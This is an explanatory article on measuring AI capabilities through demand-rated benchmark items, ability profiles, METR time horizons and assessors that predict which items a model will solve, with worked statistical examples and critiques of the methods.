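| Omni-MATH | Olympiad-level mathematical reasoning | 2 of 6 | 33% |
| ChemLLMBench | Various chemistry tasks | 2 of 8 | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 1 of 6 | 17% |
| LiveBench Math | Mathematics | 1 of 6 | 17% |
| Civil Service Examination | Logical reasoning | 0 of 3 | 0% |
| LiveBench Data Analysis | Data analysis | 0 of 4 | 0% |
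| LSAT | Reasoning and reading comprehension | 0 of 6 | 0% |
| MedCalcBench | Medical recall, data extraction and arithmetic | 0 of 4 | 0% |
| MenatQA | Reasoning about time | 0 of 2 | 0% |
| LiveBench Reasoning | Logical and spatial reasoning | 0 of 4 | 0% |
| SAT | Critical thinking, problem-solving and analysis | 0 of 2 | 0% |
| TempReason | Reasoning about time | 0 of 2 | 0% |
| TimeQA | Reasoning about time | 0 of 2 | 0% |

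A benchmark can score 0% even when its items need the claimed ability, because it can also fail by covering too narrow a range of levels. Such a benchmark can still separate models whose ability is near those levels. The score also depends on how the team translated each benchmark's claim into its own scales. The team had no scale for reasoning about time, so it listed MenatQA, TempReason and TimeQA under quantitative and logical reasoning, and all three scored 0%.

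The profiles are more useful for explaining why some researchers conclude that language models can reason and others that they can't. Zhou and colleagues rated the items of a further set of benchmarks that people cite as evidence on one side or the other. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | Typical level on the reasoning scales | Other notable demands |
|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (elementary mathematics) | About 1 | Few |
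| GSM8K | Low | Few |
| MATH-500 | 2–3 | Knowledge of formal sciences |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | About 3 | Specialist knowledge |
| OlymMATH Easy | About 3, with some at 4 | Knowledge of formal sciences |
| OlymMATH Hard | Mostly 4, with a few at 5 | Knowledge of formal sciences |
| USAMO 2025 (Olympiad proofs) | 4–5 | Metacognition, volume, atypicality |

A 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger R1 model correctly answers nearly all of GSM8K, 61.8% of OlymMATH Easy and 13.3% of OlymMATH Hard. The profiles suggest that it reasons up to about level 3 or 4 and struggles beyond that. Someone who saw only the GSM8K result could argue that it reasons well, while someone who saw only the OlymMATH Hard result could argue that it hardly reasons at all.

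The annotations also suggest that some benchmarks become harder without requiring more reasoning. GPQA Diamond is a harder subset of GPQA that developers often quote as a test of reasoning. GPT-4o gave its items higher levels for knowledge and calibration than the full set, but slightly lower levels for reasoning. If GPT-4o is right, a model could improve on GPQA Diamond largely by knowing more science.

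### Language models as raters of their own tests

GPT-4o rated the demands, screened the items, helped to grade the answers, and was one of the 15 models tested, so the evaluation may be circular. If GPT-4o misses a trap in a question, it may rate the item as easy and then fail it, and other language models may well miss the same trap.

Zhou and colleagues reply that GPT-4o's ratings agree with those of people and other language models, and that the ratings help predict which items a model will solve, including models from other companies. They also checked whether GPT-4o failed more often on items where its rating differed from the human consensus. The average correlation across the 18 scales was −0.06, which they take as a sign that the two are mostly unrelated. But the correlations ranged from −0.35 for attention to 0.38 for applied sciences, so positive and negative values cancel out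 in the average. With about 50 items per scale, chance alone would produce a correlation beyond ±0.28 on about one of the 18 scales, and five are that large. The average therefore can't rule out a problem on particular scales, though the large correlations don't prove that the ratings are circular.

Little independent evidence exists on how well language models rate difficulty, and it comes from a different task. Ehara (2026), in *Predicting Disagreement with Human Raters in LLM-as-a-Judge Difficulty Assessment*, had two open models place 10,004 English sentences on the six-level scale that language teachers use, from A1 to C2. GPT-OSS-120B put only 30 sentences in the top two levels. Qwen3 put 436 in the second-highest level and none in the highest. The models may underuse the top of the scale, or the set may have contained few hard sentences.

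Ehara does not report how often the models agreed with two expert raters, but the results suggest they disagreed on roughly half to two-thirds of ratings, depending on the model and the expert. This estimate comes from a method for spotting disagreements that did about as well as chance, because the precision of such a method is roughly the share of ratings that disagree. The models' confidence was also a poor guide to which ratings were wrong, scoring 0.54 to 0.57 on a measure where 0.5 is chance.

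These results probably understate what GPT-4o can do with ADeLe's rubrics. Ehara's models had to answer with a single label, without reasoning first, and their instructions described each level but gave no example sentences. A disagreement could also be as small as one level, about the typical difference between GPT-4o and the human consensus in ADeLe. Both studies suggest that ratings are more trustworthy when averaged over many items than when used individually.

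### Overlapping scales and too few hard items

If two demands almost always rise together, evaluators can't tell from a model's failures which one it couldn't meet. Most of the scales have low or moderate correlations with one another, but the scale for conceptualisation, learning and abstraction has the only two correlations above 0.8, with metacognition and with logical reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues answer that two abilities are distinct if someone could write an item that needs a lot of one and little of the other, even if such items are rare in existing benchmarks. This is a fair defence of the definitions, but it doesn't help anyone who has to use the current items. They accept that future versions should have more carefully selected items.

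Some scales also have too few items at the top. The collection has 1,390 items at level 5 on knowledge of applied sciences, but only 19 on attention, 13 on mind modelling and one on verbal expression. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, got 84% of the whole collection right, and much stronger models have come out since. Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric, covering levels 5 to 10+, for items rated 5+ on the first. The old ratings would remain valid, but people may find it hard to judge such difficult items, as the human raters already reported trouble with items beyond their expertise.

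### Human difficulty and missing abilities

The levels reflect how hard tasks are for people, which may differ from how hard they are for machines. A question that people need a graduate degree to answer may require only simple recall from a language model. Zhou and colleagues left out some human abilities, such as working memory and processing speed, because these are not very informative about AI systems. They argue against building a list of abilities only from the behaviour of AI systems, because the systems change too quickly and the scales should be understandable to people.

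The results mostly support the demand ratings. For each scale, the *Nature* supplement looks at the items on which no other demand was higher. Models did worse as the rated demand rose on every scale except spatial reasoning, and the correlation was stronger than −0.25 on 14 of the 18 scales. It was weak for spatial reasoning, mind modelling, everyday knowledge and social sciences. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of suitable items. That may be right, but these could also be the areas where what humans find difficult differs most from what models find difficult.

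The rubrics don't cover navigation, images, sound or the control of robots, and few of the items resemble the work of an agent. The researchers excluded tasks that call for long pieces of writing because a language model had to be able to grade every answer. This helps explain why verbal expression has so few hard items.

The scales also leave out how a system tends to behave, such as how willing it is to take risks. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues for measuring these tendencies. They would need a different kind of scale because more is not always better. For example, a system can be too cautious or too reckless.

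## Estimating a model's ability profile

To estimate a model's abilities from the demand ratings, Zhou and colleagues measure how its success rate falls as each kind of demand rises.

### From success rates to an ability

For one scale, such as knowledge of natural sciences, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Run the model on all 16,108 items and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. Keep only the items on which no other demand is higher than the demand for natural sciences.
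3. Group these items by their natural-science level, from 1 to 5, and work out the model's success rate at each level.
4. Add an artificial sixth point, with a success rate of 0% at level 20.
5. Fit a falling logistic curve to the six points.
6. Find the level at which the curve crosses 50%, which is the model's ability.

The same steps for the other 17 scales complete the profile. The curve has the formula

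P(success at level l) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − l))),

where θ is the model's ability and a is the steepness of the curve. This is the two-parameter formula from item response theory, with the rated demand in place of an estimated difficulty. But the calculation uses only one model's results, so adding ten stronger models to the comparison leaves θ unchanged.

Ideally, each curve would rest on pure items, which need only one ability, but such items are rare. Testing every combination of levels is impractical, because 18 scales with six levels each allow about 100 trillion combinations. The filter in step 2 is a compromise. The medical question about the 58-year-old man, rated 5 on applied sciences and 4 on natural sciences, counts only towards applied sciences. An item rated 3 on both logical and quantitative reasoning, and no higher on any other scale, counts towards both.

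No item in the collection is rated 0 on every scale, so the curves have no data at level 0. The curves also don't have to start at 100%, and for early language models they often start much lower. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following even the simplest instructions.

### Llama-3.1-405B on natural sciences

For natural sciences, 3,785 items pass the filter. Llama-3.1-405B, the largest of the Meta models tested, got 62% of them right, and its curve crosses 50% at level 4.3. A model with an ability of 4.3 can still fail items below that level. If the steepness were 0.7, for example, it would solve 91% of items at level 1, 71% at level 3 and 38% at level 5.

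Zhou and colleagues use this case to show how ability differs from average performance. Of the 3,785 items, 699 are at level 5. If the test included 500 copies of each of those, they would make up 99% of it, and the model's average would fall below 40%. But its ability would still be 4.3, because its success rate at level 5 would stay the same and each well-filled level has equal weight in the fit.

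That is a good argument against averages, but copies are an easy case. Replacing the level-5 items with level-5 items from a new benchmark would leave the ability at 4.3 only if GPT-4o rated the new items consistently and they made similar demands on the model's other abilities.

Zhou and colleagues made a smaller version of the test, ADeLe-Light, by randomly removing 90% of the items whose demand profiles closely resembled those of their ten nearest neighbours. The 15 models' profiles on the remaining 6,179 items looked similar to the originals, which is somewhat reassuring. But these items come from the same 20 benchmarks, so the result provides little evidence about how the profiles would change with new benchmarks.

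### How the method shapes the numbers

The filter doesn't fully separate one ability from another. Suppose most items at level 4 on natural sciences also require level 4 logical reasoning. A model that knows the science but reasons badly will fail them, and its estimated knowledge will be too low. The same model would get a higher estimate on items that required less reasoning. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on how demands are correlated in the collection. The ability estimate therefore depends partly on which items are in the test, though not on which other models are tested.

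The filter also works less well as the level rises. At level 1 it removes every item with any demand above 1, but at level 5 it removes nothing because no rating can be higher than 5. The hardest items on each curve, which matter most for judging a strong model, are therefore the least pure.

Levels with 100 or more items all get the same weight, and smaller levels get weight in proportion to their size, so that the crowded middle levels don't dominate the curve. But even 100 items leave a margin of error of about 10 points, and some levels have far fewer. Verbal expression has only one level-5 item, so a model's success rate at that level can only be 0% or 100%, and the estimate for that scale depends almost entirely on levels 1 to 4 and the artificial point.

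The artificial point at level 20 carries half the total weight of the fit. The level is that high because nobody could plausibly succeed there. By the rule of thumb behind the scales, one person in 10^19 could solve an item at level 20, and far fewer people than that have ever lived. For Llama-3.1-405B on natural sciences, the point makes almost no difference, since a curve that crosses 50% at 4.3 with a steepness of 0.7 falls to 0.002% by level 20.

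The artificial point matters a great deal for a model that hardly gets worse as the items get harder. Suppose a model solves 90%, 89%, 88%, 86% and 85% of the items at levels 1 to 5. A least-squares fit to those five rates alone crosses 50% at about level 19. Adding the artificial point moves the crossing to about level 9. Both figures are extrapolations, because the model took no items above level 5.

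There is also a small difference between the definition of ability and the number that Zhou and colleagues calculate. They use the area under the curve from level 0 upwards, which for a logistic curve is

area = ln(1 + e^(aθ)) / a.

For a strong model, the area is nearly the same as θ, the 50% point. With a steepness of 0.7 and a 50% point of 4.3, the area is 4.4. The difference is larger for weak models. With the same steepness and a 50% point of 1, the area is 1.6. The area can't be negative, which suits a scale that starts at zero. But a weak model with a published ability of 1.6 may succeed on fewer than half of the items at that level.

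### The profiles of 15 models

Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 models from three families, none newer than early 2025. Six were OpenAI models, ranging from the old Babbage-002 to o1. Babbage-002 got only 10% of the whole collection right. Five were Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The other four were models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters that DeepSeek trained on the output of its reasoning model R1.

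Levels on the five knowledge scales mostly rose with model size, and small models had low levels even when they had learned from a much larger model. The DeepSeek models and OpenAI's o1 models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did better on logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, abstraction, identifying relevant information and, less predictably, mind modelling. Even the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model showed gains on the last two. The 14-billion-parameter model reached 4.5 on quantitative reasoning, 4.3 on logical reasoning and 4.2 on abstraction.

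Step-by-step reasoning is a likely cause, but the comparison was not quite even. The researchers also asked the other models to reason step by step, but limited their answers to 2,000 tokens, while the reasoning models could use 16,384. The higher limit could explain some of the gap. The DeepSeek and Llama models also differed both in their original training and in whether they had learned to reason at length.

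The result for mind modelling is the least secure. The scale has few hard items, and it is one of those on which rated demand only weakly predicted failure. An alternative explanation for the result is that many of the items are logic puzzles about people, which a better reasoner would solve without any special grasp of what others think.

The profiles also showed diminishing returns to size. In both the Llama and DeepSeek families, abilities on nearly every scale rose only slightly from the second-largest model to the largest. Average scores had flattened too, but an average can't exceed 100%, and some items may have wrong answer keys, so a flat average might only mean that models are near the highest score the test allows. Zhou and colleagues argue that the ability scales have no such ceiling. Their argument is stronger for Llama-3.1-405B on natural sciences, where the 50% point lies within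 the tested range, than for any ability above 5.

The curves were steeper for some scales than for others. For attention and for knowing the limits of one's knowledge, models went from mostly succeeding at levels 1 and 2 to mostly failing at level 5. The curves for social sciences and humanities were much flatter, so a model's level on that scale poorly predicts which items it will get right.

### Working out which ability was missing

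The ADeLe method estimates each ability separately, so if a model fails an item that demands two abilities equally, the failure counts against both. In 2023, Burden and colleagues introduced measurement layouts, a method that estimates all the abilities at once and so can determine how much each one contributed to a failure.

A measurement layout is a Bayesian network that relates a system's abilities and an item's demands to the probability that the system will succeed on that item. The researcher starts with a range of possible ability levels and uses each result to update how likely each level is.

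Suppose a model's logical reasoning and its knowledge could each be at level 2 or level 4, with all four combinations equally likely. Assume it passes an item 90% of the time when both abilities meet the item's demands, and 10% of the time otherwise. The model fails an item that needs level 3 in both. It then passes one that needs level 3 knowledge and only level 1 reasoning.

| Strong at | At the start | After the failure | After the success |
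|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 25% | 4% | 8% |
| Reasoning only | 25% | 32% | 8% |
| Knowledge only | 25% | 32% | 75% |
| Neither | 25% | 32% | 8% |

After the failure, weak reasoning and weak knowledge are equally good explanations. The success makes it likely that the model has the knowledge, so weak reasoning becomes the best explanation for the failure. The result is a range of probabilities instead of a single level, which shows how much doubt remains. It also gives predictions, such as a 23% chance that this model succeeds on a new item that needs level 3 reasoning and little knowledge.

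The drawback is that the researcher has to decide in advance how abilities combine. In the example, a model needs both. But some tasks allow one ability to make up for another, as when a person recognises a friend by voice when it is too dark to see a face. If the layout treats such a task as needing both, it will lead the researcher to attribute failures to the wrong ability. The ADeLe filter doesn't require this decision, but it treats each scale as if the others didn't matter.

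*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) applied measurement layouts to AI agents in a contest about cooperation. The agents took part in five kinds of simulated social situation, including haggling, organising workers' collective action and agreeing on a pub. Contestants wrote only the software around the language model, so nobody could win by using a more powerful model. The final round used situations that the contestants hadn't seen. In some, copies of an agent formed the majority, and in others a single copy had to fit in with a group of unfamiliar agents.

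Some agents did moderately well at negotiation but struggled when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm. The layouts could not explain every agent's results. This can happen because a layout explains failures only through the demands it includes. If an agent fails because its software loses track of an earlier promise, and the layout does not include memory as a demand, the estimated abilities will fit its results poorly. A social situation also changes with the other participants, so its demands are harder to rate in advance than those of an exam question.

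### Testing the method on artificial agents

Nobody knows a real model's true abilities, so its estimated profile can't be checked directly. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) therefore tested their profiling method on synthetic agents, whose abilities are known.

To test an estimation method, a researcher picks the abilities of an imaginary agent, say level 2 on one scale and level 4 on another, and simulates which items the agent would pass given the items' demands. The method then receives only the simulated results. It has recovered the abilities if its estimates are close to 2 and 4.

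This kind of test can expose a poor set of items before anyone pays to run a real model on it. Suppose every item demands exactly as much memory as attention, and success requires both. An agent with level 2 memory and level 4 attention would pass the same items as one with the levels reversed, so no method could tell them apart.

Prunty and colleagues report using synthetic agents to validate the recovery of abilities. This test can't establish whether real models behave like the synthetic agents, which researchers build to fail when their abilities fall short of the demands. A real model may also fail because a question is oddly phrased, or pass because it has memorised the answer.

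Their method uses the ADeLe approach to rate items, but with a different list of 18 capabilities, chosen for general office work instead of specialist knowledge. The list covers four families:

- memory
- executive control, such as directing one's behaviour towards a goal
- understanding of objects and space
- social and communicative capabilities.

It includes working memory, which ADeLe leaves out.

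Prunty and colleagues then profiled six AI systems. Performance varied more across capabilities than across model families, and the systems tended to have the same strengths and weaknesses.

However, comparisons between capabilities depend on the rubrics. Prunty and colleagues define the levels separately for each capability, guided by intuition about how many people would reach them. If they set the bar for level 4 higher on working memory than on theory of mind (understanding what others think), every system will look worse at working memory. Comparing two systems on the same capability avoids this problem.

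### Time horizons as a profile with one ability

The best-known ability estimate in AI uses a single demand, which is how long a task takes a person. The evaluator METR gives models software tasks and calculates each model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. A curve for this has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^a),

where t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the model's horizon and a is the steepness. This is the same logistic curve as before, with the logarithm of human time as the demand level. A model with a horizon of four hours and a steepness of 0.8 would succeed on about 75% of one-hour tasks and 25% of 16-hour tasks.

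Hours are easier to interpret than levels on a rubric, and people can measure them. But a task can take a long time because it has many simple steps or because one step is very hard, and a time horizon doesn't distinguish between these cases. It also doesn't show why a model fails.

The curve also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by replacing the straight line with a flexible curve. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, though the assumption held fairly well elsewhere. A model therefore needs only a small improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, but a much larger one to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian's estimates also predicted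 held-out results better than the standard estimates did.

The human times are uncertain. METR averages the successful human attempts at a task, and estimates the time if nobody succeeded. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) added this uncertainty to the calculation of time horizons. If the recorded times were all too long or too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.

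The trend was much steadier, with the horizon doubling time changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that affects all tasks equally moves every model's horizon by the same factor and does not change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler says METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could distort the growth rate. Testing this would require data that METR has not published.

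### When models outgrow the items

Estimating a model's ability requires items that the model fails as well as items that it passes. If a model passes nearly every item, the results show that its ability is high but not how high.

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. It recalculated the time horizons of 14 models, and the new values generally fell within the old margins of error. But when Claude Opus 4.6 came out soon afterwards, its estimated time horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains that the model had nearly exhausted the tasks. Few of them were very long, and for many of those, the time a person would need was a guess.

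The interval is lopsided, since the estimate is 2.3 times as long as the lower end and the upper end is 5.5 times as long as the estimate. Enough medium-length tasks remained to rule out a much weaker model, but too few long tasks remained to rule out a much stronger one.

In November 2026, METR updated its measurements by adding tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The report's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". With the new tasks included, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra have a horizon of about a working week, according to Faisal (2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*), and horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

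Longer tasks bring back the failures needed to estimate a model's time horizon, but they are expensive to test on people. METR had to estimate how long people would take on the new ones, so errors in human times matter more. If the times were off by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considered, a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

The same thing happened on a separate set of tasks that models must answer without first writing out their reasoning. Because the model had solved nearly everything in the set, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a range for its horizon of 8 minutes to an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. Even the low end is above the 7 minutes that the same project had expected models to pass by 2028.

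ADeLe has the same weakness. The best of the 15 models still succeeded well above 0% of the time at level 5, and Zhou and colleagues say that abilities above 5 are extrapolated beyond the data. They expect that adding items at levels 7 or 8 would leave the estimates for older models unchanged, because those models would fail nearly all of them. That is reasonable for a model with an ability of 4.3. But for o1 on its best scales, the new items would replace an extrapolation that relies on the artificial point at level 20, and the estimate could change a lot.

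Harder items of the same kind may also fail to reveal what models are bad at. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes open-ended tasks in METR's November update that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Developers can train models intensively on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but judgement is much harder to check this way. A model can therefore have a time horizon of a week on checkable software tasks and still fail at a shorter task of another kind, which a scale based only on time cannot represent.

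## Predicting success on new tasks from a profile

The simplest way to use an ability profile is to compare it with an item's demands, one scale at a time. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a system with four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system should fail because the item requires level 4 of the second ability and the system has only level 2. The comparison also gives a reason for the failure and suggests that the system would do better if its second ability were higher or if the item demanded less of it.

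DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter model has an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, and a typical GSM8K item demands about level 2. Zhou and colleagues argue that cutting this ability to 3 would hardly affect the model's GSM8K score, but that cutting it to 1 would lower the score a lot.

Real items can demand many abilities at once, and a model with an ability of 4 still fails about half of the items at level 4, so a useful prediction is a probability of success. In the ADeLe study, the most accurate way to estimate this probability was to learn it from the model's past results.

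### Training an assessor

An assessor is a second model trained to predict whether a given AI system will succeed on a given item, without running the system on it. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate assessor for each of their 15 language models. Each assessor takes the 18 demand levels that GPT-4o gave the item, plus unguessability, and outputs a probability of success.

The predictor was a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees. One tree might first check whether an item needs formal science above level 3 and then, for items that do, whether it is multiple-choice. Each path through the tree leads to a group of similar training items, and the tree's prediction is the share of that group that the language model got right. Every tree learns from a different random sample of the items, and the forest averages their predictions. The trees can learn from the data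 how the abilities combine, so nobody has to specify this in advance.

Zhou and colleagues compared this with two assessors that use an item's text instead of its demand levels. The first represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that words used in similar ways have similar numbers. It averages the embeddings of all the words in the question and passes the average to another random forest. The second is Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on the full text of the questions to predict success.

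Training and testing the demand-based assessor took about 4 seconds per language model on a laptop processor. The embedding version took 160 seconds, and the fine-tuned Llama took 300 hours on a graphics processor. These times exclude the time GPT-4o took to rate the items, which it has to do only once per item.

### Two ways to score a prediction

A good assessor should give higher predicted probabilities of success to the items the model gets right than to the ones it gets wrong. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well it does so. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half.

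Suppose a model gets three items right and two wrong. The assessor had predicted a 90%, 70% and 40% chance of success on the items the model got right, and 60% and 20% on the items it got wrong. The success has the higher probability in five of the six possible pairs of a success and a failure, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

AUROC does not measure whether the probabilities themselves are accurate, so halving every prediction in the example would leave it at 0.83. Expected calibration error measures this accuracy. To compute it, the evaluator sorts the predictions into ten bands (0–10%, 10–20% and so on), compares the average prediction in each band with the actual success rate, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more items. If an assessor predicts 90% for 100 items and 80 succeed, the gap is 10 points.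 If it predicts 30% for another 100 and 32 succeed, the gap is 2 points. The calibration error over both bands is 6 points, or 0.06.

An assessor needs to be well calibrated and to distinguish the items a model will get right from those it will get wrong. One that always predicts the model's overall average has almost no calibration error on familiar material, but its AUROC is only 0.5 because it gives every item the same score.

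### How well the demand levels predict

Zhou and colleagues ran three tests. In the easiest, they split the whole collection at random into ten parts, trained the assessor on nine and predicted the tenth, so the training data included other items from the same tasks. In the second test they held out whole tasks, and in the third they held out whole benchmarks.

| | Familiar tasks | Held-out tasks | Held-out benchmarks |
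|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, demand levels | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| AUROC, word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| AUROC, fine-tuned Llama | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Calibration error, demand levels | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.037 |
| Calibration error, word embeddings | 0.032 | 0.047 | 0.114 |
| Calibration error, fine-tuned Llama | 0.043 | 0.075 | 0.121 |

The detailed figures come from the preprint by Zhou and colleagues. The main text of the *Nature* article gives the same results for the demand levels, to two decimal places, and the same AUROC for both rivals on held-out tasks. For held-out benchmarks, it says only that the rivals' predictive power "suffers a much greater decrease". The averages give more weight to language models with higher accuracy. Without the weighting, the embeddings would score 0.52 instead of 0.48 on held-out benchmarks, and the other two figures in that column would barely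 change.

On familiar tasks, the assessor that uses demand levels ranks items no better than the fine-tuned Llama does, although its probabilities are much better calibrated. On new tasks, it ranks items better. Zhou and colleagues think the text-based assessors learn features of the wording that correlate with success on the training benchmarks but not elsewhere.

The AUROC of 0.84 may partly reflect differences in difficulty between benchmarks, because the test pools items from very different ones. GPT-4o got 99% of the items right on a benchmark about date arithmetic and 27% on ChemLLMBench. Suppose a model succeeds on 95% of the items in one benchmark and 30% in another of equal size. An assessor that gave every item its benchmark's average would have an AUROC of 0.85, but it could not tell apart any two items from the same benchmark. The result on familiar tasks therefore doesn't show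 that the assessor can predict which problems on a single mathematics exam a model will solve. The result on held-out benchmarks is stronger evidence, since the assessor has no average for a benchmark it has never seen. Even there, some of its success may come from telling easy benchmarks from hard ones.

A held-out benchmark may also closely resemble one the assessor trained on. The 20 benchmarks come from only nine papers, and several of them test reasoning about time, so an assessor tested on one of these may have trained on another.

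### Weaker predictions for reasoning models

The averages also hide a difference between kinds of model. The table shows AUROC for five of the 15 models, the last three of which are reasoning models.

| | Demand levels, familiar tasks | Demand levels, held-out benchmarks | Fine-tuned Llama, held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
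| OpenAI o1-mini | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek 32B | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study, predictions from the demand levels ranked items from new benchmarks hardly better than the fine-tuned Llama's did (0.710 compared with 0.704), though they were far better calibrated (an error of 0.015 compared with 0.095). The weakness in ranking matters because the strongest models released since then, like o1, reason at length.

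Zhou and colleagues offer two explanations for the general drop on new material. The collection covers the possible combinations of demands unevenly, so a new benchmark may require a combination for which the assessor has few examples. The collection also has too few very hard items, so the assessor has few examples of the best models failing. They expect better coverage to bring predictions for new benchmarks up to the level of familiar ones, but have not tested this. They also argue that the true predictive power is higher than measured, because mistakes in GPT-4o's ratings and in the grading make some results impossible to predict.

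The collection consists of short-answer questions, so the experiment provides no evidence about agents or long tasks. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a forum post by a secondary author of the ADeLe paper, raises the question of why systems that handle advanced mathematics may struggle to play a long game such as Pokémon. An assessor trained on exam questions has no examples of that kind of failure to learn from. The researchers also deliberately removed ambiguous and subjective questions from the collection, although real users ask them.

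### How many demand levels an assessor needs

The supplement by Zhou and colleagues repeats the experiment with fewer inputs. The figures are again average AUROC.

| Inputs | Familiar tasks | Held-out tasks | Held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| 11 broader scales | 0.825 | 0.797 | 0.745 |
| The 6 most informative | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| All except atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
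| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |

On new benchmarks, a predictor that uses six inputs does almost as well as one that uses 19. The six are unguessability, knowing the limits of one's knowledge, formal sciences, abstraction, logical reasoning and identifying relevant information. Someone who only wants predictions could therefore skip most of the ratings. Zhou and colleagues advise against dropping scales permanently, because the most useful ones vary between families of models. For example, knowledge of natural sciences ranks fourth for the DeepSeek models but isn't among the top ten for the OpenAI or Llama models.

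The three features in the last row of the table predict success on familiar tasks fairly well on their own, even though they have little to do with the abilities that benchmarks are supposed to measure.

The choice of a random forest also matters. Logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the demands, scored 0.801, 0.781 and 0.710, and only 0.607 for o1 on held-out benchmarks. The effect of one demand probably depends on the others, which a weighted sum cannot capture.

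### What the profile predicts on its own

The assessor learns from the item's demand levels and the language model's record on about 14,500 other items, without using the ability profile. Its accuracy is therefore evidence that the demand levels are informative, but only indirect evidence that the 18 abilities are.

To test the profile itself, Zhou and colleagues tried a formula that needs no training. For each scale, it uses the same kind of logistic curve as the ability estimates, with the steepness fixed at 1, to turn the gap between the model's ability and the item's demand into a probability, p. It then combines the 18 probabilities with a chance of guessing correctly, g, which is 0.25 for a question with four options:

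prediction = ((p₁^r + … + p₁₈^r + g^r) / 19)^(1/r).

The number r sets how much the weakest scales count. With r = 1, the formula is an ordinary average. As r approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, which low values pull down more.

In the example with four abilities, the gaps are 1, −2, 3 and 2, which give probabilities of 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. Leaving out guessing, their ordinary average is 67% and their geometric mean is 52%, whereas the direct comparison suggested a clear failure. Multiplying the probabilities, as if the system had to pass four separate tests, would give 7%. An average lets a surplus of one ability make up for a shortage of another, even when an item needs both.

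The formula still ranks items reasonably well. The best of the three values tested, r = 0.25, gave an average AUROC of 0.757 and a calibration error of 0.106. That AUROC is slightly higher than the assessor's 0.747 on held-out benchmarks, but the comparison isn't fair. The supplement reports no held-out test for the formula, so the abilities were probably estimated from the same items used to test it. On familiar tasks, where the comparison is fairer, the assessor ranks items clearly better and has about a tenth of the calibration error.

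The formula also did better with ADeLe's scales than with two other ways of rating items. It scored 0.700 with Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to sort questions by the kind of thinking they require, and 0.671 with a set of six everyday uses of AI, such as summarising and reviewing work.

If a developer publishes only an ability profile, users can therefore roughly rank tasks by difficulty, but they need the model's result on every item to get trustworthy probabilities of success.

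### Rival predictors

The two baselines in the ADeLe experiment could have been stronger. One averaged GloVe word embeddings, which date from 2014. Averaging discards word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" look identical. The other was a fine-tuned Llama, a small model from 2024. GPT-4o reasoned step by step about every item before rating it, so some of the advantage may come from GPT-4o understanding the items better rather than from the scales. When the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B rated the items, predictions were moderately worse. The results with the two other sets of ratings suggest that the scales contribute something. A more demanding test would compare the scales with modern embeddings, or with a strong model that estimates the chance of success directly.

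Human forecasts are a natural comparison for profile-based predictions, and they are poor. The supplement cites a study by Carlini that found people's forecasts of GPT-4's performance on individual tasks were only marginally better than chance. It also cites a finding by Vafa and colleagues that people tend to overestimate how well language models will perform, particularly larger models when the stakes are high.

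Evaluators can also estimate a language model's chance of success by asking it to state its confidence, or by having it answer several times and checking whether the answers agree. The second approach requires attempting the task, so it doesn't help when the aim is to avoid an expensive or risky attempt. Schellaert and colleagues found that an external assessor predicted results on more than 100 BIG-bench tasks better than the models' own confidence did.

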